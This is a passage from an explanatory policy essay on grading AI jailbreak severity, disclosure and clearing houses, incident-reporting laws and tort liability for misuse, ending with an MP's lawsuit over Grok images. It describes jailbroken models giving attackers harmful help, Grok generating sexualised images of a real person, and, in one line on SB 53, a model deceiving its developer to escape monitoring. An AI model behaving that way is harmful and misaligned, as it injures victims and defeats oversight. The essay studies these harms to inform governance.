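Applying the scale to Anthropic's Log4Shell example shows that capability gain matters more than the other axes. Log4Shell was a flaw in a small piece of logging software that a great many companies used, and it let attackers take over the computers running the software.

A jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell before anyone has announced it scores high for capability gain, because Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have found the flaw then. The assessor also scores how many other flaws the same method can find, how much work an attack would take and who knows the method, and adds those scores.

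Today the capability gain is zero, so the assessor does not score the other axes. The jailbreak is rated CJS-0 even if its wording is widely posted on hacking forums and works on the first try.

Severity can also rise. A method known only to one trusted person scores zero for discoverability, but it gets the maximum score the day someone posts it. A grade is therefore valid only for the day of the assessment, and companies should date it and reassess when the method leaks or other tools gain the same capabilities.

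The moving baseline makes sense for deciding which attack to worry about, but Anthropic counts other AI models among the existing tools. If one jailbreak works equally well on five companies' models, each company can point to the other four and score it near zero, much as each could excuse itself from being the only one to suspend a flawed model. The scale would be fairer if assessors left out of the baseline any model that the same jailbreak also unlocks.

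Mozilla's bounty programme for AI flaws, 0DIN, has a score that treats this case in the opposite way. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* calculates

score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.30S + 0.30F)

where V is the share of companies affected, M the share of models, S the share of test subjects the method can be adapted to, and F the average fidelity of the answers, or roughly how fully they deliver what the attacker asked for. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak works on 3 of 5 companies, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 subjects, with 80% fidelity. The score is 10 × (0.15 + 0.105 + 0.20 + 0.24) = 6.95 out of 10. A jailbreak that spreads to more companies scores higher, even if all it gets attackers is information from a public library.

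0DIN's number is better for judging how badly the industry's safeguards have failed, so a developer needs it when deciding whether to warn competitors. Anthropic's is better for judging how much danger a failure adds, which a developer needs to know when deciding whether to call in its engineers overnight.

### Companies grading their own flaws

A company that grades a jailbreak of its own model benefits from a low score. It wants to advertise that its models withstand expert attacks, and if it pays bounties by severity, a low score also saves it money. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that companies usually grade against unpublished criteria, so one company may treat a jailbreak as an emergency while another sees it as minor. Companies do listen to Gleave's team at FAR.AI, but they dispute how severe its findings are, decide alone when to update their safeguards and don't promise to act.

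Anthropic's published scale is a large improvement on secret criteria, and its rule against lowering a grade prevents one obvious form of cheating. But the company still chooses the four scores. An assessor who wants a lower total can decide that the jailbreak needed "skilled prompting", or that some other tool could have produced the answer with enough effort. A method also scores lower for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. That is reasonable as a measure of danger, but it slightly rewards secrecy and gives a company one more reason to favor agreements that keep reporters quiet.

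Anthropic wrote the scale after Amazon's researchers found a bypass in Fable 5 that cost Anthropic almost three weeks of sales. That bypass would score very low for capability gain, because Anthropic found in its own tests that weaker models could do what the researchers had got Fable 5 to do. The idea behind the capability-gain axis is still sound, but Anthropic's competitors should have as much say as Anthropic in the final version.

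People who find flaws have interests too. Someone hoping for a $25,000 reward or a well-attended conference talk will tend to think the discovery is serious, and an organisation that tests models for a living benefits when people worry about jailbreaks. Letting finders grade the severity of flaws would therefore replace the developer's bias towards understating it with a bias towards overstating it.

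Proposals for settling disputes over reported flaws usually include an outside referee. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposed a disclosure process with an independent panel to settle disputes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let the developer grade a report first and the finder appeal to an independent expert. The developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and it would have to publish how often it did so. Their approach seems about right, because most reports are minor and don't need a referee, while a company that overruled the experts 30 times in a year would have to explain why.

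### A shared clearing house

A clearing house would take one report and pass it to every company that needs it. The most developed attempt at one is FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting website that researchers from MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and several other institutions released on 1 July 2026. Longpre and colleagues designed it with advice from 49 experts at 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

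They thought the website was necessary because of problems they found when they surveyed 12 existing systems. Only 3 let people report anonymously, while 9 allowed public disclosure and 8 coordinated with other organisations. One form had 7 fields and another had 53. Most forms asked for the model's name but not other details engineers need, such as the version and whether the person had used the company's own website or somebody else's product. Many AI researchers didn't know that the channels at OpenAI and Anthropic existed.

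A person using FLARE-AI first answers whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the site explains which authorities to contact and doesn't accept the report. Otherwise the reporter answers further questions that depend on the earlier answers. Only six fields are compulsory, but the reporter can fill in up to 30. The site then produces a file in a standard format that other organisations' software can read, and suggests which developers, databases and government agencies should get it. The reporter chooses among them, or downloads the file and sends it personally.

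One destination for FLARE-AI reports is CERT/CC. Carnegie Mellon University says its experts there will review the reports and, when warranted, coordinate disclosure with all the affected companies. A jailbreak could then go through much the same process as the student's router flaw, ending with an identifying number and a public notice.

For now this is mostly a plan. Zhu and colleagues described the website at launch as a demo that could deliver reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. It can't make a company reply, and it doesn't grade anything. Longpre and colleagues warn that a central collection of unrepaired flaws would be a tempting target for attackers. Their site avoids this danger by keeping no copies of reports by default. A full clearing house couldn't avoid it so easily, because its staff would have to keep the jailbreaks long enough to test them.

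Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an organisation that does much more. It would check who its reporters are, grade every jailbreak on one scale and notify the affected companies and governments at the same time. It would set a limited embargo, help companies share fixes, pay the finder from a fund that developers contribute to, and then let the finder publish with credit. It would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long they took to fix.

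Paying for the fund would give developers some influence over the organisation that grades them. Fixing their contributions regardless of grades would reduce the problem. The organisation would also need authority to publish when a company doesn't answer. CERT/CC gets results even from companies that would rather ignore it, because they know it will publish a notice after 45 days.

Parts of this already exist. The Frontier Model Forum has an agreement that lets its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, share information about jailbreaks, but it leaves out companies that haven't joined, and the public can't see how much anyone uses it. A US executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a government clearing house for cybersecurity flaws, and Anthropic has promised to take part. A government body can get companies' attention more easily than a university website can. But after the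 suspension of Fable 5, some finders and companies may hesitate to report an unfixed jailbreak to officials who might shut the product down, so an independent route is still worth having.

### What developers must report to governments

The law now requires some developers to report to governments. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026 to developers that train models with extremely large amounts of computing power. New York's RAISE Act, which amendments in 2026 brought closer to California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 with a 72-hour reporting deadline for developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

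In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, sets specific deadlines for these reports. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its safety chapter, which contains the deadlines, and Meta declined to sign.

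| Rules | Deadline for a first report |
|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days after discovering the incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | 72 hours |
| Illinois | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

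Article 73 of the AI Act sets separate deadlines for reporting serious incidents involving high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The general limit is 15 days, with shorter limits for deaths and the most serious disruptions. The EU has since postponed the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems until at least December 2027.

These deadlines are shorter than CERT/CC's 45 days, but they start from a different event. CERT/CC's clock starts when somebody reports a flaw, while the AI laws mostly cover harm that has already happened. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any of the following: somebody gains unauthorized access to a model's weights or tampers with them, causing death or injury; a catastrophic risk materializes; a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury; or a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, making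 a catastrophe materially more likely. "Catastrophic" here means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

Under that definition, SpaceXAI wouldn't have had to tell California about the universal jailbreaks that FAR.AI found in Grok 4.5, because a jailbreak that nobody has yet used to cause a catastrophe isn't an incident. The law also wouldn't have covered the millions of sexualised images that Grok made. The EU's wider definition includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so it might well cover such images, but it also requires that the harm has occurred.

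The EU is stricter with ordinary software. Since 11 September 2026, its Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of digital products to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw, and to follow up within 72 hours, even if no one has been hurt. The Act mainly covers products that people buy and install, so it often won't cover a chatbot that runs on a company's own servers. It is odd that the maker of a baby monitor can have a shorter reporting deadline than the developer of a model that could help with a biological weapon.

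Anthropic has voluntarily gone further than the AI laws require by promising to investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, notify the appropriate parts of the US government and share its new safeguards so that officials can test them. A similar legal duty would treat companies equally, and a severity scale would help to keep it manageable. Developers could be required to report only jailbreaks at CJS-3 and above (or the equivalent in biology) within 72 hours. Officials could then read every report instead of being overwhelmed by trivial ones, such as tricks that make a chatbot swear. Someone other than the developer would have to be able to check the grades, because developers would otherwise rate very few jailbreaks at CJS-3 or above.

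### What users and the public should hear

Users most need a warning when they can act on it. If a bank's customers learn that a jailbreak lets strangers get malware from the model behind its chatbot, they can do nothing about it, and early publicity mainly helps attackers. With prompt injection, deployers can restrict what their agents may do long before the developer has a fix, so developers of hosted models, like publishers of open ones, should warn deployers about a serious prompt injection vulnerability almost at once. A warning about a jailbreak can usually wait until the developer has fixed it.

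The public needs less detail but has the weakest rights. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law, which is sensible while a flaw is unfixed. From 2027, its Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary without company names. Readers will learn roughly how many incidents there were but not which product to avoid. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want figures on the number of jailbreaks and the repair time for each model. Those would be far more useful to a hospital choosing a supplier, and attackers would learn nothing from them.

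Counts of reported flaws would need careful reading. A company that pays well for reports and answers them promptly will get more of them, so for a year or two it may look worse than a company that only offers an inbox nobody reads. Repair times are harder to misread, so customers could use them to compare companies, for example if one typically takes four days to fix a severe jailbreak and another takes four months.

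## How liability rules treat harm done through misuse

A developer that takes four months to fix a severe jailbreak may have to compensate people harmed in the meantime. In the United States, that depends mostly on tort law, which lets an injured person sue whoever wrongfully caused the injury. Judges have made most tort law case by case, and it varies by state, so a lawsuit that succeeds in one state may fail in another. Tort law covers AI without special legislation because it imposes a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure people or damage their property. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) concluded that developers already faced considerable liability under tort law, although hardly any court decisions showed how much.

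### What a victim has to prove

Imagine that a criminal jailbreaks a coding model and uses it to break into the controls of a cold-storage warehouse. The refrigeration stops overnight and $2 million of food spoils. The police never find the criminal, so the warehouse's owner sues the developer for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. The owner has to show that four things are more likely true than not:

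- The developer owed the owner a duty of care.
- It breached that duty by being careless.
- Its carelessness caused the loss.
- The loss is a kind of damage that courts compensate.

Most negligence cases involve no dispute about duty. But Choi (2024) notes in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that people usually have no duty to prevent somebody else from doing harm, unless they have a special relationship such as custody or have actively increased the danger. A plaintiff suing over misuse will argue that the developer increased the danger by supplying the tool.

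To decide whether a developer breached its duty of care, a jury compares it with a reasonably careful developer. Ignorance of a technique that competent developers commonly use is no defense, but the developer isn't required to have adopted research published only a month earlier.

Causation may be the hardest part to prove. The owner has to show that the criminal used this model, which could be impossible without the developer's logs, and that better safeguards would have prevented the break-in. The developer can answer that the criminal would have switched to another model. Courts sometimes help victims with this sort of problem. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a ruling that if an act is wrongful because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it.

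Spoiled food is property damage, so the owner easily meets the last requirement. Many other victims of misuse would struggle to meet it. Choi explains that courts often dismiss claims for purely financial loss, and that emotional distress often isn't enough without a physical injury. Someone who loses $5,000 to an AI-written scam, or whose colleagues see a fake nude picture of her, may therefore have a weak negligence claim, however careless the developer was. Other laws may help these victims.

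### The Hand formula

In 1947 Judge Learned Hand proposed a way to decide what counts as careless, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard. Omitting a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of taking the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. Since few precautions remove a danger completely, P should be the amount by which the precaution reduces the probability.

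Suppose a safeguard costs $5 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $1 billion harm from 2% to 0.5%. The expected yearly loss falls from $20 million to $5 million. The safeguard prevents $15 million of expected loss, three times its cost, so a developer that leaves it out is negligent. If a second safeguard would cost another $10 million a year and cut the chance from 0.5% to 0.2%, it would prevent only $3 million, so the developer may leave it out even though some danger remains.

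The burden also includes what honest users lose. If the first safeguard blocked $12 million worth of legitimate work a year, its full burden would be $17 million, and omitting it would no longer be negligent. A developer relying on such a figure would have to show that no narrower safeguard could do the same job.

Jurors rarely work with an equation. California's standard instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, tells them to decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted. The chance of a new kind of attack also can't be estimated very precisely. But if a $50,000 repair is estimated to prevent millions of dollars of expected harm, it is still worth making even if that estimate is ten times too high.

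The jury can also consider what other companies do, although this doesn't settle whether the developer breached its duty. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case in which a tugboat had no working radio receiver. Most tugboats didn't carry one, but the court still found a breach of duty, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo that was lost without it. A developer therefore can't defend itself merely by showing that its competitors are just as lax. A published benchmark such as FAR.AI's Minimal Standard might give jurors a better comparison, although no court has to adopt it.

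Choi thinks the test for doctors, who escape liability if they follow an established school of practice, may suit AI developers better while they still disagree about methods. The test would protect a company that made a defensible choice between two kinds of classifier. It would also make it harder for a court to condemn the habits of a whole industry, as the tugboat court did.

### When the user's crime is no excuse

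The warehouse's developer will say that a criminal did the damage. Lawyers call such an act an intervening cause, and it can break the chain of causation between the developer's carelessness and the loss. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, the modern trend is to excuse the defendant from liability only if the misuse was unforeseeable.

A related rule fits AI safeguards closely. Ramakrishnan cites the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, under which a crime doesn't excuse a defendant whose conduct was negligent because that crime was likely. For example, a burglar's guilt wouldn't excuse a night watchman who left a lock broken. Florida's highest court reasoned similarly in 2008 when it recognised that an organisation holding anthrax had a duty to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill.

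Like OpenAI in the Raine case, most developers would struggle to call misuse unforeseeable when their own terms forbid it. Choi adds that courts have sometimes treated hijackers as a foreseeable danger, which would also matter in a case about prompt injection. But foreseeability is a flexible idea, and judges can use it to reject claims they think unwise. Some courts have protected gun makers from liability for shootings on policy grounds, and in 2005 Congress gave them broad protection by statute. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that AI developers differ from gun makers because they can build safeguards that separate good uses from bad ones, at least some of the time, whereas nobody knows how to make a gun that can defend a home but can't be used for murder.

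The developer's liability depends heavily on how the criminal got into the warehouse. Suppose he used a jailbreak that had been on a public forum for a month, and the developer had received a report of it. A classifier to block it would have cost $100,000 and cut the chance of a $2 million loss during that month from 30% to 5%, preventing $500,000 of expected loss. Since that is more than the classifier would have cost, the developer was negligent in leaving it out. The criminal's act doesn't excuse the developer, because the classifier was meant to prevent that kind of crime.

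Suppose instead that the attacker spent three weeks inventing a method that good testers had missed. Only a much stricter filter would have stopped him, and it would have cost customers $20 million a month in blocked work. In return, it would have removed a 1% chance of the same $2 million loss, which is an expected loss of $20,000. A court might still call the crime foreseeable, since every developer knows that skilled attackers exist, but the owner would lose the case because the developer hadn't been careless.

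A developer may also be liable for a flaw it didn't know about but should have found. When a random search finds universal jailbreaks for $58 each, a jury could easily decide that a careful company would have run such a search.

Developers may also need to take expensive precautions against skilled attacks if the possible harm is large enough. A precaution that removes a 1-in-100,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe is worth $10 million, so a developer whose model could help someone make a pathogen can't justify inadequate precautions on the grounds that expert attackers are rare.

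### Paying even without fault

Under strict liability, whoever causes certain kinds of harm has to pay for it, however careful they were. American courts already apply it to activities they consider abnormally dangerous. If rubble from a neighbour's blasting hits you, or a neighbour's pet tiger bites you, you don't have to prove the neighbour was careless. Weil, a law professor, thinks courts should treat the development of the most advanced AI the same way.

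Weil argues that courts hearing negligence claims usually examine small precautions, not the decision to go ahead. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the danger it created. By the same logic, a developer that does all the usual testing probably wouldn't be liable if someone jailbroke its model to run an enormous internet scam, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold. Strict liability would give that developer a reason to invent better safeguards, or to delay release until it had them. It would also leave that decision to the people who know most about the model.

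Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, replies that negligence can cover the decision to release a model. A Pennsylvania court has held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A jury would be unlikely to accept a developer's defense that its model was dangerous but nobody knew how to make it safer. This reply is persuasive for extreme cases, but it depends on judges letting juries hear such claims, and Ramakrishnan accepts that judges sometimes dismiss them.

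Strict liability for every misuse would go too far. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to rob a cryptocurrency wallet. Few people would want to hold the developer liable for that, just as few would want to hold a college liable for teaching the same course. Limiting the rule to abnormally dangerous abilities would avoid this result, but a court would then have to decide which abilities qualify. Carrying out a whole attack on a power grid surely would, and finding bugs in a student's homework wouldn't, but many abilities fall in between. To classify those, a court would have to weigh their dangers against their benefits, as it already does in negligence cases.

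### Why benefits to other people matter

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that it would make a developer pay for all the harm its model does while other people keep most of the benefit. For example, a programmer may pay $20 for help that saves a company from a $50,000 break-in. A developer facing that liability might abandon a service that does much more good than harm.

For example, suppose the $5 million safeguard described earlier belongs to a feature that finds bugs in programs, and the feature earns its developer $8 million a year before the cost of safeguards and compensation. The expected harm is $20 million a year without the safeguard and $5 million a year with it.

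| Rule | Most profitable choice if the feature stays | Developer's yearly result | Expected harm it doesn't pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | Leave the safeguard out | $8 million gain | $20 million |
| Negligence | Install it | $3 million gain | $5 million |
| Strict liability | Install it | $2 million loss | None |

Under both negligence and strict liability, the safeguard is worth buying. But under strict liability the developer still loses $2 million a year with the safeguard in place, so it will drop the feature. If users gain $40 million a year beyond what they pay, dropping it leaves society $38 million a year worse off. If they gain less than $2 million, the feature does more harm than good and should be dropped, but under negligence the developer would keep offering it and victims would bear the remaining losses.

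Weil proposes that governments reward the benefits separately, with grants or tax credits, and still make developers pay for all the harm. In theory, developers would then take full account of both. Ramakrishnan doubts that any government could target the rewards precisely enough. A developer with a large general subsidy would still have a reason to refuse each answer that might lead to a lawsuit. For example, almost everyone who asks how much of a common medicine is safe to take wants to avoid an overdose, but a developer that must pay whenever a user misuses the answer would be tempted to make its model refuse everyone. To prevent that, the subsidy would have to reward particular answers.

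For ordinary dual-use help, such as programming and medical information, Ramakrishnan's argument is more convincing than Weil's. Weil's case is stronger for abilities with few honest users, such as designing a dangerous pathogen. The public loses little when a model refuses to help with that, so strict liability would destroy much less benefit. Under a negligence rule, victims always bear the losses that remain after the developer has taken reasonable care, and it is hard to see why they should when they got nothing out of the model.

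### Treating a model as a defective product

A third approach would treat an AI model as a product, like a car or a toaster, and make liability depend on whether it was defective. American product liability law combines strict liability with rules much like negligence. Whether software counts as a product is unsettled, though the trial judge in an early chatbot case decided that it did.

The warehouse owner would probably claim a design defect. In California, the owner would have to prove that the design was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The developer would then have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks, considering whether a safer design was feasible and what it would have cost. This balancing test is close to the Hand formula, but it puts the burden of proof on the developer, which is a big advantage for an owner who can't see inside the developer's systems.

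Under another test, a product is defective if it is less safe than its consumers expected. This works well for a toaster that catches fire but can give perverse results for misuse. The people who abused Grok got the pictures they asked for, so it met its consumers' expectations, and the people in the photographs weren't the consumers. Ramakrishnan warns that a court could reject a bystander's claim for this reason.

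Product law also barely covers some of a developer's most important duties. If staff ignore a warning about an abusive account, the model's design isn't at fault. If a thief steals the weights of an unreleased model, the developer hasn't sold or distributed anything. But product law can apply to everyone in the chain of distribution, so a travel agency could be liable for a defect in a booking assistant whose model it can't change.

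Ramakrishnan is open to product liability claims alongside negligence, but not in place of it. He would make negligence easier to prove by letting a jury infer carelessness when a model plainly malfunctions, for example by encouraging a teenager to commit suicide. He would also extend a developer's duty to cover some financial and emotional harm when a model does something that would be a crime or a serious wrong if a person did it. The extended duty might help customers who are lied to by an AI sales agent. It is less clear how much either change would help victims of misuse, since a jailbroken model is doing what its user told it to.

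### Exchanging certification for protection

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes to take most misuse claims out of the courts. A government commission would license several private organisations to set safety standards. Developers could choose to join one, which would audit them every year and certify those that met its standards. A certified developer would be protected from all tort claims over other people's misuse of its models. It would lose this protection if it behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if the private organisation withdrew the certificate. The commission could close down an organisation that ignored violations.

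Ball, a policy researcher, compares AI with the telephone network. If a swindler defrauds thousands of people by telephone, the victims can't sue the telephone company, just as the victim of a crime can't sue the power company because the criminal used electricity. People use such technologies for almost everything, including almost every crime, and no company could afford to pay for all of those crimes. Ball thinks statutes and regulation deal with such harms better than juries, who have no special knowledge of AI and whose awards can differ widely in similar cases. By most estimates, only about half of the money defendants pay in tort cases reaches the victims, and much of the rest goes to lawyers.

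Lawyers also tend to sue whoever has the most money. Ball's example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up built using models from Alibaba and Anthropic. An American victim would find Anthropic by far the easiest of the three companies to sue, even if it had done the least wrong.

The telephone comparison has the same weakness as comparing Grok to a camera, because a hosted model produces the harmful material itself. Customers would be outraged if a telephone company listened to every call to cut off criminals, whereas AI developers advertise that they do something similar. The comparison is a much better fit for a company that only rents out computers. Telephone companies also got their protection along with heavy regulation, as Ball acknowledges, so the argument depends heavily on whether private certification is an adequate substitute for that regulation.

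Certifiers would compete for developers, who would be drawn to an easy standard. A demanding certifier would require the $5 million safeguard in the earlier table, with much the same result as under negligence. A lax one would let the developer omit it, keep the whole $8 million and expose the public to $20 million of expected harm. Ball relies on government audits to prevent lax certification. Certifiers would have a more immediate reason to be strict if they had to put up money that they would forfeit for careless work.

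van der Merwe and colleagues had already urged legislatures to be careful about letting compliance with regulation shield a developer from lawsuits, because regulators can fall behind the technology or under an industry's influence. Ramakrishnan also rejects the view, which he attributes to some people in the industry, that developers should owe nothing at all for misuse. He calls it "doctrinally and normatively indefensible". Ball's plan is more moderate than that because the protection has to be earned, and he allows that it might stop above some threshold, such as $500 million of property damage. In *How Should AI Liability Work*, from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, he concedes that people who hope liability will start a "race to the top" in safety "have a point".

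Still, under the basic plan, the warehouse's owner would get nothing from a certified developer whose fault was ordinary negligence. A compensation fund paid for by the protected developers would make the bargain much fairer.

### What developers would do under each rule

Liability affects a developer's decision to withdraw a model. In the earlier example of a coding model that criminals used for $5,000 frauds, suspension was worthwhile above 200 frauds a day. Suppose that the developer earns $300,000 a day from the model. With no liability, it has no financial reason to suspend the model, because it would only lose that revenue. Under strict liability, it would suspend the model above 60 frauds a day, when compensation would exceed revenue (60 × $5,000 = $300,000). That is too early, because the developer's accounts don't include what users lose when the model is suspended. A jury in a negligence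 case could count those losses and would find the developer at fault only nearer to 200 frauds a day. This assumes that the court accepts claims for purely financial loss and that victims can prove which model the criminals used.

Liability can also change which services a developer offers. Ramakrishnan points out that more people in a mental health crisis will use a chatbot for the public than one for businesses, so a company that fears lawsuits may prefer business customers, even if the public would benefit more. Ball describes a similar problem in the 1980s, when uncertainty about liability left makers of vaccines and aircraft, and even day-care providers, unable to afford insurance or sometimes to get any.

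The need to prove causation may encourage developers to publish a model's weights, which is riskier than hosting it. A hosted service keeps logs that can connect it to a crime, while the developer of an open-weight model has none. A company that wanted only to avoid paying damages might therefore choose to publish. Strict liability does nothing to discourage this, since a victim still has to prove that the model was involved. Under negligence, a developer that publishes a dangerous model without a good reason at least risks a jury finding the release itself careless.

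### The fear of written records

If an engineer writes in an email, "This jailbreak works on most requests, and we could fix it in two weeks," and the company waits six months, that email may become the most useful document in a victim's lawsuit. It shows that the company knew about the danger and could have fixed it. It could also expose the company to punitive damages, which courts add to compensation when conduct is especially bad, including when it shows reckless indifference to other people. Ramakrishnan describes how this gives companies a reason not to test their products, and not to investigate or disclose the problems they do find. In a summary for The ALI Adviser, he calls tort liability "actively perverse" in some respects, because the public relies on developers to discover the dangers of their own models.

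Kierans and colleagues argue that thorough documentation protects responsible companies. They cite research on nuclear security, based partly on interviews with judges, lawyers and insurers, which found that records of good governance can significantly reduce a company's liability and make insurance easier to get. They also say that strict documentation rules for aviation software have helped innovation by making liability less uncertain.

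A company's record of a flaw can help or hurt its defense, depending on what the company did next. An email about a jailbreak is strong evidence of care if the company repaired the flaw within a week, but damaging evidence if it did nothing. However, a company has to decide whether to look for flaws before it knows how many it will find and whether it can afford to fix them. A company that expects to do little about them is better off not looking, even though its models most need testing.

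Strict liability would only partly remove a company's incentive to stay ignorant of flaws. A victim wouldn't need an internal email about a flaw to prove carelessness, but could still use it to prove causation or seek punitive damages. Courts can reduce that incentive by holding companies responsible for flaws that a cheap test would have found. A law requiring testing and record-keeping would work more directly, because a company without records would be breaking the law. Developers should also have some protection for honest reports, so that promptly describing a flaw doesn't by itself count as an admission of fault. That protection shouldn't cover a failure to repair the flaw.

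### Harm larger than the company

A company can't pay more than it has. If a disaster would already bankrupt it, one ten times worse would cost it nothing more, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no further reason to be careful. Ramakrishnan gives an example in which a developer with $5 billion in assets might contribute to a $200 billion catastrophe. The developer can choose among three safety programmes, and the risk without any of them is 2%. For each option, the public's expected loss is the risk multiplied by $200 billion, while the developer's is the risk multiplied by $5 billion.

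| Safety programme | Cost | Remaining risk | Expected harm to the public | Most the developer can expect to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

The comprehensive programme is best for the public because it prevents $800 million more in expected harm than the advanced one, for an extra $150 million. But under strict liability, the basic programme is cheapest for the developer. Including expected compensation, it costs the developer $60 million, compared with $75 million for the advanced programme and $205 million for the comprehensive one.

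Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better here because a careful developer may owe nothing, so a company's lawyers can tell its managers that spending more on safety could save the business. On these figures, that argument works only if the court considers the advanced programme sufficient. The developer will then choose that programme, because $50 million with no liability is cheaper than $60 million. If the court demands the comprehensive programme, the developer would have to spend $200 million to avoid the same $60 million, so a company that cared only about money would return to the basic programme and risk being held liable.

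Weil recognises that a catastrophe could cause more harm than any company or insurer could pay for, and proposes punitive damages for near misses. If an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have become a catastrophe, the developer would pay for the risk of catastrophe as well as for the harm done. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, courts could in effect charge for a harm 1,000 times larger than any company or insurer could pay for at once, but only 10 times larger if there are 10. The idea seems reasonable for hacking, where small attacks are common. It is less promising for pathogens, where the first successful misuse might be the catastrophe and courts would have to estimate the damage from a disaster that never happened.

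Compulsory insurance would help with harms that insurers can cover, and it would give insurers a financial reason to inspect the developer's safeguards. Kierans and colleagues point to American nuclear power, where the law caps operators' liability at the insurance available so that victims can be paid quickly. They acknowledge that the cap does not limit the damage an accident can do.

For the largest harms, then, governments need safety rules that apply before anything goes wrong. Ramakrishnan defends negligence liability but still considers such rules urgent, and van der Merwe and colleagues would choose them over tort law if they could have only one. An inspector can check whether a developer has paid for the comprehensive programme while the company still exists and can be made to pay.

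## Court cases and statutes that are settling the question

None of the main lawsuits over harm done with AI models has reached a final judgment. So far they have produced accusations, defences and a few early rulings. At this early stage, an American judge decides only whether the plaintiff would have a valid claim if everything alleged were true. New statutes will settle some of the same questions. The broadest, the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026.

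### Jess Asato's claim against xAI

Jess Asato, a British Labour MP, had publicly criticised Musk and Grok. In January 2026, users got Grok to make pictures of her in a bikini and a video of someone chloroforming her before a sexual assault. Stanciuc (2026), in *A UK MP's lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers*, reports that she sued xAI at the High Court in London on 3 June, in Britain's first high-profile test of whether a developer is directly liable for what its tool generates.

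Asato is suing for misuse of private information and breaches of data protection law. On the first claim, she has to show she had a reasonable expectation of privacy, which the court then weighs against other people's freedom of expression. Data protection law controls what organisations do with information about identifiable people, including photographs. English courts can award damages for distress alone on either claim, so these laws may help people whose negligence claims would be weak.

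The MP's lawyers argue that Grok could produce the images only because of how xAI designed and trained it. She wants damages and a formal acknowledgement that the company acted unlawfully. In July, she also asked for an order requiring "effective and permanent technical measures" to stop Grok making manipulated images of her (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*).

The company, now called SpaceXSI, denies liability in a written defence dated 29 October, according to Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026). SpaceXSI says it removed the images that broke its terms, including the video. It left others up, and argues that sensible people would see these were "AI-generated, fictitious and implausible", so Asato had no reasonable expectation of privacy in them. On data protection, it says it "did not determine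 the content of the relevant users' prompts".

The argument about implausible pictures could go either way. English judges have protected private information that turned out to be false, so her claim shouldn't fail just because the pictures are fake. But readers could have believed that information, whereas SpaceXSI says nobody would believe these pictures. If the court accepts SpaceXSI's argument, a developer could avoid much of its liability by putting a visible "AI-generated" label on every image, which costs almost nothing. A label does little for the victim, because a sexual picture can humiliate someone even when everybody knows it is fake.

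The argument about prompts depends on who decided why and how Grok used Asato's personal data, since data protection law puts most duties on that party, the controller. Users chose her as the subject, which helps the company. Asato replies that SpaceXSI admits it rewrote users' requests to add graphic details, pulled images from across the internet and published the results from its own account. If her account of the defence is accurate, the company did much more than pass on its users' wishes, but the court hasn't made any findings. Two parties can also be controllers of the same data, so the company could be a controller even if its users were too.

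A ruling for Asato could cost the company fairly little if it only required blocking pictures of her. But Associated Press' *UK Lawmaker Says She Is Suing Elon Musk's Company* (2026) reports that she wants a precedent on liability for the design of AI systems, and such a precedent would be expensive. If 10,000 other victims each won £5,000, the company would owe £50 million. A developer that knew its image tool could undress people would then have a strong financial reason to fix it before anybody sued.

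### What Britain's Online Safety Act leaves out

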